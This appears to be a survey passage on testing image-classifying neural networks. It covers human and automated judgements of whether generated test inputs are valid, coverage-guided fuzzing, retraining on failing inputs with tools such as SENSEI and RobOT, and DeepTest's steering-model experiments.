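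XMutant (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) guides its fuzzing with explainable AI methods that estimate which parts of an input led to the model's answer. Like NSGen, it uses a signal tied to the model's decision instead of coverage, so its success would support using some kind of guidance, but not coverage in particular.

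## Human judgements of whether generated tests are valid

Most comparisons of test generators count failing inputs, but some of these failures don't reveal a defect in the network. The alteration may have made the image unreadable, or changed what it shows so that the network's new answer is correct.

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels. The input preserves its label if that label is still the seed's. Realism is a separate matter, because an image can be easy to label and still look artificial. A photograph of a house number 5 can go wrong in each of these ways:

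- **Invalid:** a tool brightens the photograph until it is almost white and nobody can read a digit.
- **Valid, but the label has changed:** Sinvad, which searches inside a generative model, turned a 5 into a house number that people read as a 1.
- **Valid, but unrealistic:** DeepJanus, which edits a vector drawing of the digit, produces black-and-white outlines. People can read many of them, but they look nothing like photographs.

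A wrong output is a true failure only if the generated input is valid and keeps its original label. An unrealistic input may still expose a real error, but perhaps not one that the network would make in use.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators against networks for MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels to increase neuron coverage as well as to cause errors. The other three, Sinvad, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, are not designed to increase neuron coverage. Feature Perturbations disturbs the early layers of a generative network.

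Each tool produced 100 failing images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which produced none for ImageNet because it has no way to describe the photographs. The intended label was "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or said the image did not belong to the task. Every survey included one image with an obvious answer, to catch careless responses.

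The table leaves out images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. Its last column multiplies the two before it.

| Task and tool | Assessors agreed | Valid | Label preserved, if valid | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 96% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
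| MNIST, DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 74% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 50% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
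| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unreadable images on the digit tasks. On SVHN, on average, only 38% of a tool's valid images kept their label. The ImageNet figures are much less certain, since Sinvad's 60% is based on the ten images the assessors agreed on. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did worse on ImageNet because it lets the generative model's internal values leave the range seen in training, while Feature Perturbations keeps them within it.

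DeepXplore and DLFuzz, the two tools guided by neuron coverage, had the highest shares of true failures on SVHN, and DLFuzz had the highest on MNIST. This is weak evidence for coverage guidance, because both tools also change the pixels of real images, which tends to preserve the label. DeepXplore makes larger changes than DLFuzz, and its "light" transformation turned some seeds almost completely white or black.

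### Correcting a count of 1,000 failures

A tester can use these rates to correct a reported count:

true failures = reported failures × share valid × share of valid inputs that keep their label

Suppose DeepXplore reports 1,000 failures on SVHN. About 770 of them (77%) are valid, and about 608 of those (79%) still show the original digit. The other 392 are 230 images that nobody can label and 162 that show a different digit.

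Of 1,000 failures that Sinvad reports on the same task, 900 involve valid images but only 81 are true failures. A tester who checked only validity would prefer Sinvad, although DeepXplore finds more than seven times as many true failures.

These estimates assume that the disputed images resemble the rest, which is probably too generous because people tend to disagree about images that are hard to read. The assessors disagreed about 32 of DeepXplore's 100 images and 26 of Sinvad's. The estimates fall to about 410 for DeepXplore and 60 for Sinvad if none of the disputed images is a true failure, and rise to 730 and 320 if all of them are. DeepXplore has the higher estimate in either case, but the rates come from one network and one digit and may not hold for others.

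The same correction could reverse a comparison between guided and unguided fuzzing. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the fuzzer guided by NLC kept 8,716 failing CIFAR-10 images and the random fuzzer kept 4,730. The share of true failures among these images is unknown for both fuzzers. If it was 90% for the random fuzzer, that fuzzer found 4,257 true failures, and the guided fuzzer would need a share above 49% to find more. Several tools in the table fall below 49%.

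### How automated validators work

Some testers replace human assessors with a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the network under test. The VAE usually reconstructs images less accurately when they differ from its training images, so testers reject any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. That threshold is difficult to choose.

SelfOracle, a validator first developed for self-driving cars, sets its threshold using only the training images. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to their reconstruction errors. The tester then chooses what share of ordinary images the validator may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, so only one training image in 10,000 should have an error above the threshold.

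Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) introduced the other validator, later named DAIV, in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel, and the score is the probability of the original image under those values. To set the threshold, the tester also needs images from outside the task, such as photographs of clothing for a digit classifier. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

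F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-measure combines precision, the share of accepted images that are digits, with recall, the share of digits that the validator accepts. Suppose there are 100 digits and 100 pieces of clothing. A loose threshold that accepts 99 digits and 20 pieces of clothing has an F-measure of 0.90, while a stricter one that accepts 95 digits and 5 pieces of clothing has 0.95, so DAIV would choose the stricter one. On real data, the best threshold for MNIST reached an F-measure of 0.99. But testers need the validator to tell readable digits from damaged ones, which is much harder than telling digits from clothing.

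Averaged over the three tasks, the two validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people on 78%, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people considered most of the images valid, so a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

The validators did worse on invalid images. Of the 95 images the assessors agreed were invalid, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of these rejections were of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, but both validators rejected nearly everything DeepJanus produced for that task, including all 46 images that people could read. Of the other 65 invalid images, which came from other tools or tasks, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none.

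DAIV did especially badly on DeepXplore's MNIST images. It rejected 65 of the 75 that people found valid and accepted all 18 that they found invalid. Every real MNIST digit has a pure black background, so DAIV can reject a digit for a faint grey background that wouldn't bother a person. It probably accepts almost blank images because its autoencoder can reconstruct them easily.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including four from Sinvad that people agreed were invalid. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on varied photographs learns enough small features to rebuild almost anything, even a meaningless combination of them. They suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and adding information from people about what images mean. Even a perfect validator of this kind would miss changed labels, because a clear 1 made from a 5 still looks like a familiar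 digit.

### Invalid tests that raise coverage

In ordinary software, an invalid test input mostly runs the code that checks input and reports errors. A neural network usually has no separate part for this, so a meaningless image activates many of the same neurons as a meaningful one. Dola and colleagues therefore asked whether invalid tests also increase coverage.

One study generated tests for four MNIST and four SVHN networks using DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that solves for inputs that activate chosen neurons. The study's validator classified 42% of the tests as invalid on average, including all of those from DeepConcolic. The share of DeepXplore's tests classified as invalid depended heavily on the transformation. On the MNIST networks, the validator rejected over 90% of the tests made by adding a small patch of random pixels, but less than 1% of those made with "blackout"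 changes.

The invalid tests had at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of the comparisons across eight networks, three tools and four metrics. This figure overstates the effect because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests to compare with. In the published tables, DeepXplore's invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of its valid ones in 27 of 32 comparisons, but DLFuzz's did so in only 11 of 32, including six ties. The valid and invalid sets also differed in size, and a larger set usually has more coverage.

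Dola and colleagues give one example with sets of equal size. On LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons by their count, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons, the first 100 invalid tests covered 35, and the two sets together covered 42. The example shows that invalid tests can raise neuron coverage, so guiding a fuzzer by coverage does not steer it away from them. It does not prove that invalid tests are better at raising coverage, because another 100 valid tests might have added as much.

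The 42% figure depends on the validator. Dola and colleagues' autoencoder classified between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST tests as invalid for three of the networks, and less than 1% for the fourth. When they replaced it with another generative model, PixelCNN++, the share rose to 100%. In Riccio and Tonella's later study, whenever people agreed about a DLFuzz digit, they judged it valid. The two studies used different images, but the contrast suggests that Dola and colleagues' rates for DLFuzz are far too high. It is safer to conclude from their result that inputs unlike the training data can raise coverage, whether or not people can read them.

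Their remedy is to make the search itself prefer familiar-looking images. They add the autoencoder's probability p(x) to DeepXplore's objective:

new objective = DeepXplore's objective + λ × p(x)

The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours images that resemble the training data. The tool keeps a failing input only if p(x) also reaches the validator's threshold. From 200 seeds per network, this version produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time to produce one valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7, and neuron coverage was the same or higher on all eight networks.

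This is a sensible design, but the comparison is circular because the search raises p(x) and the results are then judged on p(x) from the same autoencoder. Dola and colleagues did not ask people whether the new tests were readable or still had the right label. This matters because Sinvad's results on SVHN show that images can resemble the training data and still contain the wrong digit.

### Validity of tests from generative models

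Newer generative models produce sharper images that do not necessarily keep their labels. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. All three used the same genetic search, which perturbs latent vectors until the classifier makes an error. Each model started with 100 seeds per task, and the search used those the classifier got right. Afterwards, 364 people judged the failing images, with two people per image.

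The table gives the results for the larger of two perturbation sizes. It shows how many of the failing images were true failures, again meaning valid images that kept their label.

| Task | Valid, VAE | Valid, GAN | Valid, diffusion | True failures, VAE | True failures, GAN | True failures, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% | 70% | 40% | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 39% | 36% | 23% | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
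| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 32% | 62% | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 100% | 84% | 94% | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 80% | 87% | 100% | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

All three models caused a failure from at least 97% of their usable seeds, so the failure rate hardly distinguishes them. The share of true failures ranges from 4% to 86%. Diffusion did best on the photographs and worst on the digits, perhaps because Maryam and colleagues adapted a model trained on large colour pictures. The shares of true failures are somewhat lower than they would be under Riccio and Tonella's method, because the total here includes images on which the assessors disagreed.

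Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger perturbations reduce validity or label preservation across the models. But in at least one case, diffusion on SVHN, the larger perturbation raised the number of failing images from 66 to 95 and cut the true failures from 15 to 4, so a tester who tuned the tool by its failure count would have chosen the worse setting.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) introduces HyNeA, which uses gradients to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen error while limiting how much the image changes. On ImageNet, the classifiers mislabelled every test from both HyNeA and GIFTbench, the diffusion method from the earlier benchmark. People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images kept their label, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for the GAN-based tool Mimicry. HyNeA also scored highest for realism, at 0.75 on a scale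 from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 and 0.39.

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large, but the GIFTbench figure is based on only four images, which 20 people rated in two groups. In the earlier benchmark, the same method kept the label in 109 of 160 failing images (68%) for the same two classes, although the classifier was different.

Merabishvili and colleagues varied truncation, another way to keep generated images recognisable. They asked assessors only whether each image was a valid example of its class, so a "yes" covers both validity and label preservation. Lowering the truncation setting ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the acceptance rate from 52% to 68% on CIFAR-10 and from 92% to 96% on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. These gains were smaller than the gain on MNIST.

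Each of these rates comes from 25 images that had already passed automatic checks. The MNIST gain, from 11 accepted images to 20, is unlikely to be pure chance, but the CIFAR-10 gain, from 13 to 17, easily could be. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried adjusting truncation separately for each seed. On MNIST this gave one accepted failure for about every 11 seeds, compared with one for every 23 at ψ = 0.6, because seeds that would otherwise have failed the automatic checks now passed. The acceptance rate fell from 80% to 60%, but the accepted images were more varied.

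### Combining automated checks with human labels

Automatic image scores are better at comparing batches than at judging single images. Across different learning rates for the tool HyNeA, people's realism ratings had a rank correlation of 0.82 with FID, which compares a batch of generated images with real ones. FID is therefore useful for tuning, but the correlation does not show that a similar score can reliably filter single images. *TestifAI* (2026) shows altered images that have equal scores on KID, a related measure, even though some are recognisable and others are not.

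A detector that looks for the labelled object addresses the problem more directly. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026), seven people and an automated detector judged 699 generated images. The detector agreed with the people on 521, or about 75%. It rejected 99 images in which people could see the right object and accepted 79 in which they could not. Filtering images with the detector would remove some false failures, but the count of remaining failures would still need correcting.

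Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, studied photographs of power-grid equipment in South Korea that a company had edited to imitate Canadian rain, fog and snow. Only 54.2% of the edited images were judged valid. Two trained labellers rejected images with missing equipment, severe distortion or unnatural lighting. Company experts then checked that each defect, such as a cracked insulator, was still there and that no new one had appeared. The rate should be lower than one based on recognisability alone, because these checks also require realism and label preservation.

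Their own validator, HiL-TV, combines 13 measures of how an altered image differs from its original, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error. It learns from images that people have labelled, and people add more labels when its confidence is low. On the power-grid images, it reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the set, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On a set of altered CIFAR-10 images, the same accuracies required people to label 48.8% and 82.1%.

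These accuracies include the images that people labelled, which count as correct by definition. All the errors in the 96% power-grid result therefore come from the 80.5% of images that the program labelled, so the program's own accuracy was about 95%. For CIFAR-10 it was about 92%. That is accurate enough to save a good deal of work on the power-grid images, but people still had to label almost half of the CIFAR-10 set.

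## Retraining on generated tests

A network has no faulty line of code to edit, so developers usually fix it by adding the failing inputs to the training data, with the labels of their seeds, and training again. A wrong label does more harm in retraining than in testing, because the network learns a wrong answer, whereas a false failure in testing only wastes a tester's time. People confirmed only about 8% of Sinvad's house-number failures, so a network retrained on those images would learn from mostly wrong labels.

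After retraining, accuracy on new altered inputs shows whether the network has learned to handle the alteration, and accuracy on the original test set shows whether it got worse at its ordinary task.

### Why gains on failing inputs look large

Accuracy on failing inputs starts near zero, as in the experiment by Vekariya and colleagues, because the network got them wrong. It can then rise even if retraining doesn't improve the network. Suppose a network misreads 20 of 100 rotated signs before retraining and 20 after, but only 10 of them are the same signs, because training involves chance. Accuracy on the original 20 failures has risen from 0% to 50%, while accuracy on all 100 signs is still 80%.

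When a retrained network is tested on inputs that the original network failed on, part of the measured gain can come from how those inputs were selected. A fairer test uses altered images chosen without regard to whether they fooled the original network.

The images used to evaluate a retrained network must also be new to it. Rerunning a failed test is a sensible check on repaired software, but a network may have memorised the tests it was retrained on, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*. They measure improvement on a separate validation set.

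### SENSEI: training on the hardest variant

Developers have long altered training images at random, a practice called data augmentation. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether a fuzzer could choose better alterations. Their tool, SENSEI, looks for network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ρ of L(θ, t(ρ, x), y) ]

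Here L is the loss, and t(ρ, x) is the training image x altered with settings ρ, such as an angle of rotation and a distance to shift. The network should do well even on the worst variant of each image. Gradient methods handle this search badly because the loss rises and falls irregularly as an image turns or moves, so SENSEI uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Train on the original images for one epoch, a full pass through the training set, and give each image a random population of settings.
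2. Before each later epoch, make new settings by changing one value at random or by combining two existing sets. For example, (rotate 1°, shift 2 pixels, shear −0.15) and (rotate −1°, shift −3 pixels, shear 0.1) can produce (rotate 1°, shift −3 pixels, shear 0.1).
3. Apply each set to the original image and compute the loss.
4. Train on the variant with the highest loss, and keep the best settings for the next epoch.

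The settings always apply to the original image, so changes do not build up from one epoch to the next as they can in a fuzzer.

Gao and colleagues trained 15 networks on five datasets and averaged five runs of each experiment. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every alteration tried. Networks trained without augmentation averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary test images but only 4.8% robust accuracy under rotation, shifting and shearing. This baseline is low because an image fails if the network misclassifies any of its many variants, not because the tests were selected for failures.

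The table gives average robust accuracy in percent. "Worst of ten" tries ten random variants of each image in every epoch and trains on the one with the highest loss.

| Dataset | Random augmentation | Worst of ten | SENSEI, guided by neuron coverage | SENSEI, guided by loss | Retraining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 73.3 | 84.0 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.0 | 75.1 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 68.2 |
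| CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 65.8 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| IMDB (faces) | 71.6 | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 70.2 |
| SVHN | 65.6 | 75.7 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 68.3 |

Random augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. It raised robust accuracy by an average of 61 points across the 15 networks, and SENSEI added another 14. SENSEI's search mattered more with six transformations, where SENSEI reached 66.0%, compared with 43.8% for random augmentation and 59.4% for worst of ten. SENSEI and worst of ten evaluate the same number of variants and took about the same time on most datasets, so extra computation does not explain SENSEI's lead over worst of ten.

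The coverage column is better evidence for coverage guidance than most fuzzing experiments provide, because the coverage-guided version beat random augmentation by 10 to 16 points with the same transformations. Perhaps larger alterations both activate more neurons and are harder to classify, which would make coverage an indirect measure of difficulty. But loss measures difficulty directly, and guidance by loss did slightly better on four of the five datasets. It also needed less computation than coverage guidance, which increased training time by 50%.

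The last column shows results for the usual procedure of training first and fixing failures later. Gao and colleagues generated as many variants as SENSEI had used, chose the worst for each image, and retrained for five epochs. This did worse than SENSEI everywhere and worse than random augmentation on CIFAR-10 and the faces. One reason may be that the retraining images stayed fixed, whereas SENSEI finds new ones as the network improves. Five epochs is also a short time to learn from altered images, so the comparison probably understates what retraining can do.

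Accuracy on ordinary test images rose on four datasets but fell on Fashion-MNIST, from 92.8% to 89.5%. A faster version of SENSEI stops altering an image once the loss on all its current variants is below 0.001. This cut training time by 25% on average compared with worst of ten, and robust accuracy was still about 3 points higher. It saved no time on the face dataset, where the task is to predict age and very few images are easy enough to skip.

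*Towards Building Robust DNN Applications* describes an industrial trial on a company's own images of graphical user interfaces. Genetic augmentation again made an image classifier more robust than two random methods did. Developers told the researchers that such tools must not slow training and must be easy to extend to other tasks.

### RobOT: measuring what a failure is worth

A fuzzer can produce more failures than a developer can afford to train on. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, rank them using the loss. The simplest score is the loss itself, but some seeds have high-loss variants everywhere, so raw losses from different seeds are hard to compare. Their preferred score, first-order loss (FOL), estimates how much further the loss could rise within the allowed distance of the seed. If x₀ is the seed, x the test, g the slope of the loss at x, and ε the most that any pixel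 may change, then

FOL(x) = ε × ‖g‖₁ − (x − x₀) · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Suppose an image has one pixel, with a value of 0.5 in the seed, a limit of 0.1 and a constant slope of 2. At the seed, FOL is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. At 0.6, the pixel has reached its limit, and FOL is 0.2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0. A score near zero therefore marks a test that is about as bad as it can get.

When the limit applies to the overall distance between the images instead of to each pixel, the RobOT paper shortens the formula to ε × ‖g‖₂, the limit times the length of the slope vector. Dropping the second term is correct only at the seed. In the one-pixel example, the short formula gives 0.2 at both 0.5 and 0.6, even though the test at 0.6 has already reached the limit.

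RobOT's fuzzer searches for tests with very high or very low FOL, on the theory that a mixture of weak and strong adversarial examples is best for training. Its objective is similar to DLFuzz's but uses FOL in place of the neuron outputs. Wang and colleagues ran the fuzzer for as long as ADAPT, a coverage-guided generator, and retrained a network on each tool's tests. They measured robustness as accuracy on separate images made with the gradient-based attacks FGSM and PGD. The table shows the results after 20 minutes of fuzzing.

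| Dataset | Tests, RobOT | Tests, ADAPT | Robustness gain, RobOT | Robustness gain, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

ADAPT found more failures on every dataset, but those RobOT found were more useful for retraining. This is good evidence that a count of failing inputs does not measure their value as training data. It is weaker evidence against coverage, because the validation images came from FGSM and PGD, which follow the slope of the loss, as RobOT partly does. This gives RobOT an advantage. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained networks on images from the two attacks and tested them on inputs from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. Robustness was 19 to 26 points lower than on the attack images. Retraining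 on the attack images reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, with the largest drop on SVHN, from 88.8% to 87.1%.

The case for selecting tests by FOL has since weakened. RobOT reported a robustness gain 50.65% higher than that of the previous best method, DeepGini, but did not test random selection. When Wang, Wei and colleagues did, it performed about as well as choosing tests spread evenly over the range of FOL. Their own method beat random selection by 11% to 18%, RobOT's mixture of extremes by 17% to 39%, and DeepGini by 40% to 45%, so random selection appears to have been a stronger baseline than DeepGini.

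Clover prioritizes failures that persist when the input changes slightly. It makes copies of a failing input with small random changes and averages the network's confidence in the same wrong class across them. If three copies give confidences of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the score is 0.57. Clover doesn't use coverage, and it improved robustness by 67% to 129% more than ADAPT and by 48% to 100% more than RobOT.

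Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, rank adversarial inputs without access to the network's internals. They train a second model to reproduce the network's outputs, make slightly altered copies of that model, and favour inputs for which many copies give a different output from the unaltered model. They report that this ranking guides retraining effectively.

Such rankings may not hold for unfamiliar data. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) reports that random selection can outperform specialised metrics when the new data differ from the training data. It recommends that developers who can select many inputs choose a diverse set.

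### Person detection with and without coverage

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tested coverage as a condition for choosing retraining data. They used YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, and CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs. They trained a baseline on 10,000 images, used another 5,000 to generate tests, and evaluated the network on a further 4,370. Because these sets were separate, the network could not learn the evaluation images during retraining, which was possible in Vekariya and colleagues' experiment.

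A detector can find some people in a photograph and miss others, so a simple right-or-wrong oracle does not work. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for how well the predicted boxes match the labelled ones. They counted an altered image as a failure if

mAP(altered) / mAP(original) ≤ α

with α set to 0.6 or 0.3. For example, a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 gives a ratio of 0.5, which counts as a failure at the first setting but not the second. The coverage version also required the altered image to have higher coverage than the original.

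One group of failures came from ordinary changes, such as brightness adjustment, sharpening and cropping, and another came from Daedalus, an attack that fills an image with false detections. For each group, eight networks were retrained with a coverage condition and two without. The table gives the average improvement over the baseline, as a percentage of the baseline's score.

| Retraining images | Test images | With coverage | Without coverage |
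|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | Unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary changes | Attacked | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Ordinary changes | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Daedalus attack | Unaltered | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Daedalus attack | Attacked | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Daedalus attack | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Pavlitskaya and colleagues report no evidence that coverage helps. The networks without the coverage condition did slightly better in five of the six rows, but this is too little data to show that coverage does harm. Each average without coverage comes from two networks, and the study does not report repeated runs. Changing α alone moved one of these results from 58% to 69%. The coverage condition can also leave fewer images for retraining, which might explain a small deficit.

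Other studies had tested this question on small image classifiers, so a similar answer for a detector is useful. The answer also agrees with the controlled retraining comparison by Yang and colleagues.

The overall improvements are harder to interpret because, with ordinary changes, the retraining set also included the unaltered originals of the failing images, which the baseline had never seen. More photographs of crowds would probably have improved the detector anyway, and the 26% gain on unaltered images suggests that they did. Training another baseline on the extra originals alone would separate their effect from that of the altered images.

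### When fixing one weakness creates another

In *See the Forest, not Trees* (2024), Yuan, Wang and Su examined the variety of failures with far more transformations than earlier studies. They used generative models to make 1,944 transformations, such as turning an animal's head or opening its mouth, that each change one visible property, and added 44 existing ones. Each of the 1,988 could cause errors in the networks they tested with it.

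Yuan and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers, giving each search 5,000 mutations and between 10 and 1,000 transformations. Searches with more transformations found fewer failing inputs, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. They explain that changes build up less effectively when the search keeps switching transformations. For example, rotating an image that is almost dark enough to cause an error may bring it no closer to failing. A high failure count can therefore come from testing only a few weaknesses.

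Guided searches found more failures than a random version that kept every passing mutant. Both versions let changes build up, so the difference is some evidence that guidance helps. The two most effective guides were the coverage metric NLC and the entropy of the network's output, which measures its uncertainty and can be computed without access to individual neurons.

After 10,000 mutations, the searches had not found a failure for every transformation and were finding few new ones. Yuan and colleagues describe the searches as trapped among weaknesses they had already found. Chance probably explains part of this, because the published algorithm picks transformations at random. Even if every transformation caused a failure on its first use, the algorithm would need about 16,000 picks on average to use all 1,988.

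Their remedy is to test transformations instead of counting inputs. Once a transformation causes a failure, the search records it as one error and never uses it again. In most cases this found a failure for every transformation in fewer than 4,000 mutations. Counting failed transformations is more informative than counting near-duplicate inputs, but it gives a transformation that fails on one image in a hundred the same weight as one that fails on ninety.

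During retraining, when the loss for one transformation fell, the loss for about half of the others rose. Standard retraining averages the loss over all failing inputs, so the transformations with the most failures have the most effect on the average. Suppose blur produced 900 failures and rotation 100, and a change to the weights lowers the average loss on blur by 0.1 but raises it on rotation by 0.5. The overall average changes by 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.04, which counts as an improvement even though the model got much worse on rotated inputs.

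Yuan and colleagues instead average the loss separately for each transformation and add the averages. In the example, the total rises by 0.4, so training would avoid that change. They compared both methods on eight networks by measuring how often applying each transformation at random caused an error. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates for any transformation, averaged over the networks.

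| Network | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.3% | 81.2% |
| Retrained on all failures together | 10.6% | 93.0% |
| Retrained with equal weight for each transformation | 7.2% | 62.3% |

Standard retraining raised the highest rate on seven of the eight networks, while equal weighting lowered it on all eight without reducing accuracy on the original test set. The highest rate does not show how a typical transformation fared. Yuan and colleagues also report that standard retraining made the networks more fragile to about 30% of the transformations, but they measured this by loss and found that a higher loss did not always mean more errors.

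### Aiming at suspicious neurons

*White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents SUNTest, a tool that looks for neurons that tend to be active when a network makes mistakes, then generates inputs that activate those neurons more strongly. SUNTest uses the network's internal activity but doesn't measure coverage.

It first runs the training images through the network and records how often each neuron in a late layer is active on correct and incorrect answers. Each neuron gets its own threshold, based on its most common outputs. SUNTest then applies formulas that debugging tools use to find suspicious lines of code. One of them, Ochiai, is

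suspicion = a / √(F × (a + c))

where F is the number of errors, a is the number of errors on which the neuron was active, and c is the number of correct answers on which it was active. With 100 errors, a neuron active on 80 errors and 20 correct answers scores 0.80. A neuron active on 80 errors and 240 correct answers scores about 0.45, because it is often active when nothing is wrong. A network with very few training errors would give these scores little to work with.

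SUNTest's fuzzer keeps a passing mutant if it improves a score with two parts. One part adds up the outputs of a random 80% of the suspicious neurons, and the other rewards distance from earlier failing inputs. As printed, the distance formula adds up the neuron outputs in the layer before comparing two inputs, so it treats the patterns (2, 0) and (0, 2) as identical. SUNTest also learns which transformations tend to produce new kinds of failure and uses them more often.

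On eight networks and four datasets, SUNTest found an average of 29.2 to 80.9 more kinds of failure than the tools Guo and colleagues compared it with. Retraining on its tests raised accuracy by up to 8.04% more than retraining on the other tools' tests. Guo and colleagues also report that the suspicious neurons, the combined score and the choice of transformations each contributed to the results. These results support using signals from inside a network to generate training data, but the useful signal is a neuron's association with errors, which coverage metrics do not measure.

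## Faults found in real systems

Testers have reported faults in steering models, the perception software of self-driving cars, and the libraries that run neural networks. The strength of each report depends on whether anyone else confirmed the fault and on what the testers counted as a fault. A library crash is clearly a fault, but a steering model that turns slightly further in fog may still be driving safely.

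### Steering models in artificial weather

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested the networks that finished second, third and sixth in Udacity's self-driving competition. Each network takes images from a front camera and outputs a steering angle. Udacity's recordings include the human driver's steering angle, which serves as the label.

A small change in the angle is usually harmless, so DeepTest allows a margin that depends on the network's ordinary accuracy. Let y be the human driver's angle, f(T(x)) the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. A mutant fails if

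(y − f(T(x)))² > λ × MSE

The main results use λ = 5, with angles scaled so that 1 stands for 25°, the largest angle in the data. The Chauffeur network had an MSE of 0.06, so its squared error must exceed 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 to count as a failure, which is an error of about 14°. For Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, the threshold is about 18°. Because the rule allows larger errors from less accurate networks, failure counts are a poor way to compare networks.

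For simple transformations such as blur and rotation, Tian and colleagues counted failures only from settings whose average error stayed within 0.03 of the error on the original images. This filter removes large rotations, which may change the correct steering angle. It also removes any setting that the network handles badly on most images, even though a tester would want to know about that weakness. They did not apply the filter to rain, fog or the coverage-guided search.

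| Altered images | Failures, Chauffeur | Failures, Epoch | Failures, Rambo | Total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Coverage-guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |

(The running text of the paper swaps the totals for rain and fog.)

Applying the fog filter to Rambo produced 65% of the 6,339 failures, so the total mostly reflects how one network responds to one image filter. Rambo steers using the differences between three consecutive frames. Fog lowers contrast and so shrinks those differences, which may be why it affected Rambo so much more than the other networks.

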